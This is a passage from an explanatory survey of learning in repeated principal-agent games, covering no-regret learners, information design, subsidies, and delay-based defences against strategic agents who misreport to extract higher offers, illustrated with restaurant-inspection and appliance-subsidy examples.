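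A restaurant that always cuts corners would have high regret against a city that inspected every week, so the argument needs one more step. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar have the learner track how much the principal has lost by not responding optimally to the stubborn kind of learner. If the loss passes a limit, the learner switches to an ordinary no-regret algorithm. They set the limit so that the principal in question is unlikely to reach it and the learner's average regret still goes to zero against every principal.

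The city could steer either kind of restaurant if it knew which one it faced, but it may lose too much in finding out.

### What the principal needs to know about the learner

This impossibility depends on the city not knowing how quickly regret shrinks. If the city knows that the restaurant's regret never exceeds 100, it can inspect every week for 1,143 weeks. Each time a cautious restaurant cuts corners, it adds 0.7 to its regret, so it can do this at most 142 times and must follow the rules at least 1,001 times. Each time a stubborn restaurant follows the rules, it adds 0.1 to its regret, so it can do this at most 1,000 times. The city can therefore tell them apart by counting how often the restaurant followed the rules. But the no-regret assumption alone doesn't rule out a cautious restaurant whose regret could reach 801, and that restaurant could cut corners throughout the test.

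*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) gives a general method for learners whose regret stays below a fixed power of the number of rounds played so far. The principal repeats one strategy until it outweighs the rest of the learner's history, observes the response, and moves on to the next strategy. This can take an extremely long time. If each test has to be ten times as long as all earlier ones together, seven tests together take 1.8 million times as long as the first. The method also assumes that no response region is tiny, since finding such a region can take exponentially many tests even if the agent best-responds.

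Learners that forget are much easier to test. If the agent has low adaptive regret, meaning low regret over every stretch of rounds, it responds to each new strategy within a limited time, so the number of rounds needed is polynomial in the number of tests. For some mean-based learners, however, Brown and colleagues prove that the principal needs exponentially many rounds. In their games, the learner has safe actions that do reasonably well against several of the principal's moves. It abandons them only when a single move dominates its history, so the history has to grow by a constant factor for each move the principal tests. In the same games, polynomially many rounds are enough against any no-swap-regret learner.

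Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar get faster results by assuming more about how the learner adjusts. Suppose the restaurant plays a mixed strategy and always shifts it towards whatever would have been better against last week's inspection rate. The city sets a rate of 0.5 and checks whether the probability of following the rules rises. Each test takes two weeks, so the seven-step search takes 14 weeks instead of thousands. They prove this for games with two actions on each side and outline an extension to more actions for the principal. Whether it works when the learner has more than two actions is an open question.

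If the principal knows the exact updating rule, it can also learn from the size of each shift. For example, suppose a restaurant uses natural policy gradient, the rule from the Stag Hunt examples, with a learning rate of 0.1. Its odds of following the rules rise by 7.3% after a week when inspection is certain and fall by 3% after a week with no chance of one. Since $e^{0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 1.073$ and $e^{-0.1 \times 0.3} \approx 0.970$, the principal can infer payoff differences of 0.7 and 0.3, and calculate the threshold from them.

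Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove a similar result for a broad family of rules called mirror ascent, even if each update contains random noise, which the learner might add to hide its payoffs. The principal then has to repeat each move and average the results, but this doesn't slow the overall $T^{-1/4}$ rate when regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$. Both methods require the principal to see the learner's mixed strategy, though. A city that only sees whether a kitchen is clean would need many weeks to notice a 3% change in the odds.

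An agent may also respond to forecasts of the principal's strategy. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) studies agents whose forecasts are calibrated, meaning that they match what happens on average. The agent's responses are only approximately best, so the principal uses them to search for a strategy but leaves a margin for the agent's forecasting errors.

### When the principal knows how common each kind of agent is

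A principal that knows how common each kind of agent is may not need to identify the one it faces. If half of all restaurants are cautious, inspecting every restaurant at a rate of 0.3 gives the city a payoff of 0.7 from each cautious one and 0.07 from each of the others, for an average of 0.385. Inspecting at this rate is better than never inspecting as long as more than one restaurant in 21 is cautious. The impossibility result doesn't apply because the city is no longer trying to do as well as possible against each kind of restaurant.

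*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) studies what the principal can do by committing to a learning algorithm instead of a fixed strategy. The principal knows its own payoffs and a list of possible payoffs for its opponent, with the probability of each. The opponent knows the algorithm and plans its moves over the entire game.

The principal's algorithm can be treated as a menu. Each item is a long-run mixture of both sides' actions that the opponent can bring about by some sequence of moves, and each type of opponent picks the item it likes best. The principal therefore only has to choose one mixture for each type, such that no type prefers another type's mixture and some algorithm can produce the resulting menu.

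The second condition is simple if the principal wants its own algorithm to have no regret. All algorithms without swap regret have the same menu, and any larger convex menu belongs to some algorithm. The principal can therefore offer each type its mixture and switch to an algorithm without swap regret if the opponent deviates. It can compute the best such algorithm in time polynomial in the number of types and actions.

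Without the no-regret requirement, the method is efficient only if the game or the list of types is small. Even deciding whether some algorithm can hold every type to a given payoff is NP-hard. A principal that cares only about the worst type can still use an efficient algorithm. It starts with an optimistic menu and switches to a less optimistic one whenever play shows that the principal can't enforce the current menu.

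*Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) studies a principal that must estimate how common each follower type is while learning which strategy to commit to.

### Influencing agents by information alone

Suppose new clean appliances come out every week, and half of them are durable. To the consumer, a durable one is worth 0.2 more than the dirty alternative, and a non-durable one is worth 0.6 less. She buys a clean appliance only if she believes the probability that it is durable is at least 0.75. Without further information, she puts that probability at 0.5, so she never buys one.

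The government tests the appliances and puts a label on every durable one and on a share $s$ of the others. If she knows this rule, a label tells her that the appliance is durable with probability

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5s} = \frac{1}{1+s}.$$

The government can find her threshold by changing $s$. At $s = 0.5$, a labelled appliance is durable with probability 0.67, and she ignores the label. At $s = 0.25$, the probability is 0.8, and she buys. Further tests would narrow the threshold down to $s = 1/3$, where two thirds of all appliances carry the label and she buys every labelled one. If the government labelled only durable appliances, she would buy half of all appliances. Economists call this use of information Bayesian persuasion.

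Feng and colleagues (2022), another paper by Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024), and Alanqary and colleagues (2026) study how to learn agents' preferences through signals in repeated games. According to Zhang, Chen and colleagues, all three papers assume that agents are myopic and best-respond. A consumer who judged the label by her past purchases would respond to a new rule only after enough experience with it, much as the restaurant does with a new inspection rate.

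The principal also learns less about the consumer by sending signals than by offering payments. Her threshold depends only on the ratio of 0.6 to 0.2, so a consumer with values of 0.3 and 0.1 would respond to every label just as she does. If she already knows everything about both goods and prefers the dirty one by 0.4, information has no effect on her.

### What payments add

Payments can change the reward for each action separately, but a principal's own moves change the rewards for all the agent's actions together, in ways the game fixes in advance. As the inspection rate goes from 0 to 1, the stubborn restaurant's gain from cutting corners only falls from 0.3 to 0.1, so the restaurant never switches. The city therefore can't tell whether the remaining gain is 0.1 or 10. If the city could also pay the restaurant for following the rules, it could raise the payment until the restaurant switched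 and infer the gain from that payment.

Payments can also make an agent indifferent between its actions, as in the zero-sum method. The city can do this with inspections only if a suitable inspection rate exists, and none does for the stubborn kind of restaurant.

That method and the impossibility result for moves alone differ partly because they make different assumptions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues assume that regret stays below $C\sqrt{T}$, while the impossibility proof allows any regret whose average goes to zero. If the city knew such a bound, it could tell the two kinds of restaurant apart even without payments. The clearer advantage of payments is speed. A principal that can pay learns the payoffs of any learner within the bound in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game, while one that can only make moves may need exponentially many rounds against a mean-based learner.

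## What if the agent misleads the principal on purpose?

Most of the methods so far assume that the agent ignores how its answers affect later offers. But a forward-looking consumer with a gap of 0.4 may refuse a subsidy of 0.5 to get a higher one later, as in the first section's example.

### When refusing a good offer pays

How long she is willing to hold out depends on her discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. She values a gain next week at $\gamma$ times the same gain this week, either because she is impatient or because she may have left the programme by then. Suppose the government offers 0.5 for $k$ weeks, then moves to 0.6 for good if she has refused every time. If she accepts 0.5, she gains 0.1 a week from the start. If she refuses, she gains nothing for $k$ weeks and 0.2 a week after that. Refusing is better for her if

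$$\gamma^k\,\frac{0.2}{1-\gamma} > \frac{0.1}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \gamma^k > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If the government keeps adding 0.1 after every $k$ refusals, more patient consumers hold out for longer. The table shows how large $\gamma$ has to be:

| Weeks at each offer | To refuse 0.5 | To refuse 0.6 as well | To refuse 0.7 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
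| 10 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.994 |

The seven-week binary search is much easier to manipulate because it adjusts the offer immediately after every answer. If she refuses 0.5 in the first week and answers honestly afterwards, the next offer is 0.75, and the search ends at 0.508 instead of 0.406. The offer of 0.75 alone gains her 0.35, so she benefits from refusing if $\gamma$ is above about 0.24.

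In economics, an information rent is the extra amount an agent gets because the principal doesn't know its payoffs. According to *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards*, a principal that can't see the agent's rewards can't stop it from raising this rent by acting as if its rewards were different. The rent has a limit, but the agent can reach it only if it also knows the principal's rewards. The consumer could push the subsidy almost to 1, but if she held out for more, the government would do better without her purchase. In their later paper, Dogan and colleagues add that an agent that knows less can extract less.

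A no-regret algorithm doesn't protect a principal from an agent who misleads it on purpose. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) considers a buyer who accepts only very low prices. The equivalent in the subsidy example is a consumer who accepts only subsidies of 0.9 or more. A no-regret government learns to offer 0.9 and keeps 0.1 a week. It has no regret in the usual sense, because the consumer would have refused every smaller offer. The paper therefore uses strategic regret, which compares the principal's earnings with what it would have earned by making the best fixed offer to an honest agent. Here the strategic regret is 0.5 a week.

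### Waiting before using an answer

The table suggests a defence, since the consumer has less reason to lie if the government reacts more slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, turn this into a general method. Their principal ignores each of the agent's answers for $D$ rounds. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the argument goes as follows:

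1. An answer in round $t$ can't change any offer before round $t + D$.
2. Seen from round $t$, everything the agent can earn from then on is worth at most $\gamma^D + \gamma^{D+1} + \dots = \gamma^D/(1-\gamma)$.
3. The agent therefore never gives an answer that costs it more than this amount in the current round.
4. To keep that cost below a chosen $\varepsilon$, the principal needs a delay of

$$D = \left\lceil T_\gamma \log\frac{T_\gamma}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil, \qquad T_\gamma = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

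Here $T_\gamma$ is the agent's horizon, roughly how many rounds ahead it cares about. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the delays are:

| Discount factor | Horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 rounds | 11 rounds |
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | 70 rounds |
| 0.99 | 100 rounds | 922 rounds |
| 0.999 | 1,000 rounds | 11,513 rounds |

The agent can still tell small lies. A consumer facing a long delay may refuse a price of 0.405, because this costs her only 0.005. The principal therefore needs a search that tolerates errors of up to $\varepsilon$. While it waits, it could rotate among $D$ separate searches, each using only its own past answers, but that could multiply its losses by $D$.

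Haghtalab and colleagues do better with a search for the price a buyer will pay. Their search applies directly to the subsidy, because a government that values a clean purchase at 1 and offers a subsidy of $s$ is in the same position as a seller who charges $1-s$. The government offers the midpoint of its current range for the gap and sets $\varepsilon$ to a quarter of the range's width. If the consumer accepts, the government lowers the upper limit to the midpoint plus $\varepsilon$. If she refuses, it raises the lower limit to the midpoint minus $\varepsilon$. While it waits to use her answer, it pays a subsidy it already knows is enough.

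In the first test, the range is 0 to 1, so the offer is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.25. If she refuses, hoping for a better offer, the government concludes only that the gap is at least 0.25, which is true. Each test removes a quarter of the range, and the true gap always stays in the part that remains.

The government loses far more with this protection than in an ordinary search. With $\gamma$ = 0.9 and honest answers, it makes 12 tests in the first 650 weeks and narrows the gap to between 0.387 and 0.419. It loses about 140 compared with a government that knew the gap, mostly because it pays 0.9 or more during the first three waits. The rest of a 10,000-week game adds less than 30 to the loss. The total is small compared with the 6,000 the government could have kept, but the seven-week search with a myopic consumer lost only 2.54.

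In general, the regret of this search grows as $\log T + T_\gamma\log T_\gamma$. No method can avoid a loss proportional to $T_\gamma$, so this rate is close to the best possible for agents with long horizons.

An earlier rule by Amin and colleagues is simpler and doesn't require the principal to know $\gamma$. The seller lowers the price slightly after each refusal and never raises it. In a 10,000-week game, the government would reduce the share it keeps by about 1% after each refusal. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the consumer accepts by the time the subsidy reaches 0.455, because she would gain too little by holding out longer. The government loses up to about 580, mostly by overpaying 0.055 a week. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) shows that rules in this family can't avoid regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, and gives a faster rule that discourages buyers from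 refusing prices below their value.

Haghtalab and colleagues also have a version for an unknown $\gamma$, which runs several searches side by side with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. The agent may mislead the fast searches, but the slow ones are reliable. The principal starts from the ranges found by the slowest searches and adds those of faster ones as long as all the ranges still overlap. For a fixed gap, this multiplies the principal's loss from the agent's patience by about $\log T$. They leave open whether a principal can avoid this increase.

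### Where delay works and where it doesn't

The agent has to believe that the principal will wait. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that the principal commits to its algorithm in advance, and describe a third party that withholds the agent's answers for $D$ rounds.

The delay can also be impractically long if the agent is patient. A consumer who discounts the future by 5% a year has a weekly $\gamma$ of 0.999, and the formula gives her a delay of more than 200 years. Making offers daily instead of weekly wouldn't shorten the delay, because her horizon would contain seven times as many rounds. The defence is practical for agents who may leave soon or whose needs are short-lived. Amin and colleagues give the example of advertisers who are promoting a film before its release or want to reach people who have just looked at their product.

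Small lies can do more damage in other games, because an agent that is close to switching between two actions can hurt the principal a lot while giving up almost nothing. Haghtalab and colleagues solve this for security games, in which a defender spreads limited protection over $n$ targets and an attacker picks one. The defender's best allocation also leaves the attacker with as little as possible, so it must protect any target the attacker picks at least as well as the current allocation does. Each attack therefore gives the defender a lower limit on one target's protection, and a lie can shift that limit only slightly. The search needs a number of attacks roughly proportional to $n$, while earlier methods for honest attackers needed up to $n^3$.

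The guarantee is much weaker for general games. The bound grows with the inverse volume of a ball that fits inside the region where the agent gives the response the principal wants. If the principal has six actions and the ball has a radius of 0.1, the inverse volume is about 19,000.

### Private types and unseen actions

In these models, the principal sees the agent's action and knows its own payoff from each outcome, apart from any randomness in the agent's payoffs. *Learning to Lead* drops both assumptions. Suppose the government can put a household on one of three support programmes each week. How much the household likes each programme depends on its circumstances that week, which the paper calls its type. The government announces the probability of each programme for each type the household might report. The household reports a type, truthfully or not, and the government draws a programme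 using the announced probabilities. The household then takes a hidden action, and the government observes only the outcome and its own reward.

The household knows everything, including the government's algorithm. The government doesn't know how common each type is, what either side gains from each programme, or the household's discount factor. The government's algorithm has three parts.

**Delay.** The government waits before using a report, as in the method of Haghtalab and colleagues. If no reward exceeds $B$ in size, then with a delay of $\ell$ rounds the household never gives up more than $2B\gamma^\ell/(1-\gamma)$ in the current round. Since the government doesn't know $\gamma$, it sets $\ell$ to about $(\log n)^2$, where $n$ grows almost in proportion to the length of a long game. For any fixed $\gamma$ below 1, this delay eventually becomes long enough.

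**Sector tests.** The government then learns what each type prefers. Reports don't depend on the overall level or scale of the household's rewards, so with three programmes, each type's preferences amount to a direction on a circle. The government attaches two slightly different lotteries, tilted in opposite directions, to two reports. The household chooses the lottery whose tilt is closer to its own direction. If it gives the same report for many weeks, all types point into one half of the circle. If it gives both reports, each half contains at least one type. The government splits the halves that contain types and tests again, as in a binary search.

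With more programmes, a type has several angles instead of one, and a matching procedure groups the angles that belong together. The government never learns which direction belongs to which circumstances, and doesn't need to. The required number of rounds grows only as a power of $\log n$, while the error shrinks as $n^{-50}$.

**Cautious optimism.** In the remaining rounds, the government uses a variant of UCB to learn its own rewards. It chooses the probabilities that look best under an optimistic estimate of those rewards, but considers only schemes that would make honest reporting optimal for every set of household preferences that still fits its estimates. It keeps each scheme in place for $\ell + 1$ rounds so the household can't quickly influence the next one.

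The resulting strategic regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. It is measured against the best scheme a fully informed government could use with a myopic household. Asking for reports helps here, and *Learning to Lead* contrasts this rate with results for general contracts without reports, where regret grows almost in proportion to $T$.

The guarantee only applies to very long games. In a game of a million rounds, the formula for $n$ gives a delay of 81 rounds and sets aside about 531,000 rounds for the sector tests. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $B$ is 1, that delay limits the sacrifice to 0.004 a round. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the limit is 89, which is too high to constrain the agent. The formula would bring this limit below 0.01 only in games of more than $10^{16}$ rounds.

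### Learning first and then committing

A simpler plan is to explore for a fixed period and then commit to one incentive for the rest of the game. *Learning Against a Strategic Agent in Principal-Agent Games* (2026) studies this plan in a game with continuous types and actions. If the agent is myopic, repeated interaction lets the principal overcome the information rent. If the agent isn't myopic, the paper describes the outcome as "more nuanced".

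In the running example, one difficulty arises when the government commits after seven weeks, because the consumer's answers in those weeks then determine all later payments. By answering as if her gap were 0.8, she gets a subsidy of about 0.80 for the rest of the game instead of 0.41.

If the principal explores for longer, the agent has to give up more to tell such lies. Amin and colleagues divide the game into phases, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of a phase, the seller offers every price on a list many times, then uses the best one until the phase ends. The buyer has no reason to lie in the later part, because her answers there don't affect future prices. If she lies in the early part, she has to turn down many good deals before she benefits from a lower price.

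Random offers have a similar effect. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) explains that few random prices fall close to the buyer's value, so she can lie only a few times without losing much. If the government makes 100 random offers between 0 and 1, only about ten fall within 0.05 of the consumer's gap. Lying about any other offer loses her at least 0.05.

The phased method's regret is at most of order $T^\alpha + T_\gamma^{1/\alpha}$, ignoring logarithms, where $T$ is the number of rounds, $T_\gamma$ is the buyer's horizon, and the seller chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a million rounds, the first term is 1,000. The second term is 100 if the buyer's horizon is 10 rounds, but a million if it is 1,000 rounds. In the latter case, the bound is useless because it is at least as large as the number of rounds.

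### Agents as patient as the principal

If the agent doesn't discount, no algorithm can solve the problem. Suppose a consumer's gap is either 0.4 or 0.8. A government that knew the gap would keep 0.6 a week if it was 0.4 and 0.2 a week if it was 0.8. Let $q$ be the share of weeks in which a consumer with a gap of 0.8 buys clean. She must receive at least 0.8 per clean purchase on average, or she would do better by always buying dirty.

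A consumer with a gap of 0.4 can copy the consumer with the larger gap exactly and gain at least $0.4q$ a week. She will only do something else if it is at least as good for her, so the government keeps at most $0.6 - 0.4q$ from her. It keeps at most $0.2q$ from the consumer with the larger gap. Compared with what it would keep if it knew the gap, the government loses at least $0.4q$ a week with the first consumer and $0.2(1-q)$ with the second. The larger of these losses is smallest at $q = 1/3$, where both are 0.133. The government therefore loses at least 0.133 a week with one of the two consumers, however long the game lasts.

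Amin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any pricing algorithm, there is some buyer against whom the seller's strategic regret is at least $T_\gamma/12$. Without discounting, $T_\gamma$ equals $T$, so the loss over 10,000 weeks is at least 833. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, the lower bound is 0.83. Their proof also relies on imitation. A buyer can act throughout as if she had any other value, so the whole game is equivalent to a single sale in which she states a value and has no reason to lie. No such sale can capture close to the full value from every possible buyer.

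The principal can learn even a patient agent's payoffs. If the government draws every subsidy at random and never uses the answers, the consumer has no reason to lie, and her answers soon reveal the gap. But as Amin and colleagues point out, the principal can't benefit from this information, because the agent would answer differently if its answers affected later offers. Discounting helps only if the principal is more patient than the agent. The principal can then wait to use the answers until the remaining rounds hardly matter to the agent but still matter to the principal. If both discount at the same rate, the two-consumer argument still holds, with $q$ as the discounted share of weeks.

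The limit applies to a single agent that stays in the game. It doesn't arise if each consumer deals with the government only once, though Scheid and colleagues' methods then need successive consumers to have the same gap. A government that deals with many similar households at once could set each household's subsidy using only the other households' answers.
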